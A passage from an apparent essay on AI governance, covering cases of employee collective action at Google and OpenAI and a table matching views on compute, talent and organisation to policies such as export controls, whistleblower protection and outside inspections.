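Collective refusal has worked when staff wanted something specific. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, although the Pentagon found other suppliers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had legal control of the company but could not run it without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

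Those employees were defending their chief executive, and many also had valuable shares at stake. A demand to stop a profitable training run would probably attract far fewer signatures. Employees could still influence developers, even if their pressure were less effective than a compute cap. If enough of them refused to work on a model until it had passed an outside safety test, management might choose the test over the delay.

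### How the views line up with policies

People who emphasise organisation have less use for either kind of lever, because counts of chips and staff do not reveal how a lab is run. They would put more weight on inspections and on duties that apply to the whole company. The table shows which policies follow most naturally from each view:

| View | Policies it favours | Policies likely to disappoint if it is right |
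|---|---|---|
| Compute decides who leads | export controls, chip monitoring, caps on compute | visa restrictions, resignations |
| Talent is the binding input | open immigration, protection for whistleblowers, collective refusal | chip controls against rivals with strong researchers |
| Compute and talent are complements | caps on total research compute, together with policies on researchers | thresholds for single training runs, any lever used alone |
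| Organisation makes the difference | outside inspectors, company-wide safety duties, incident reports | rules based only on counts of chips or staff |
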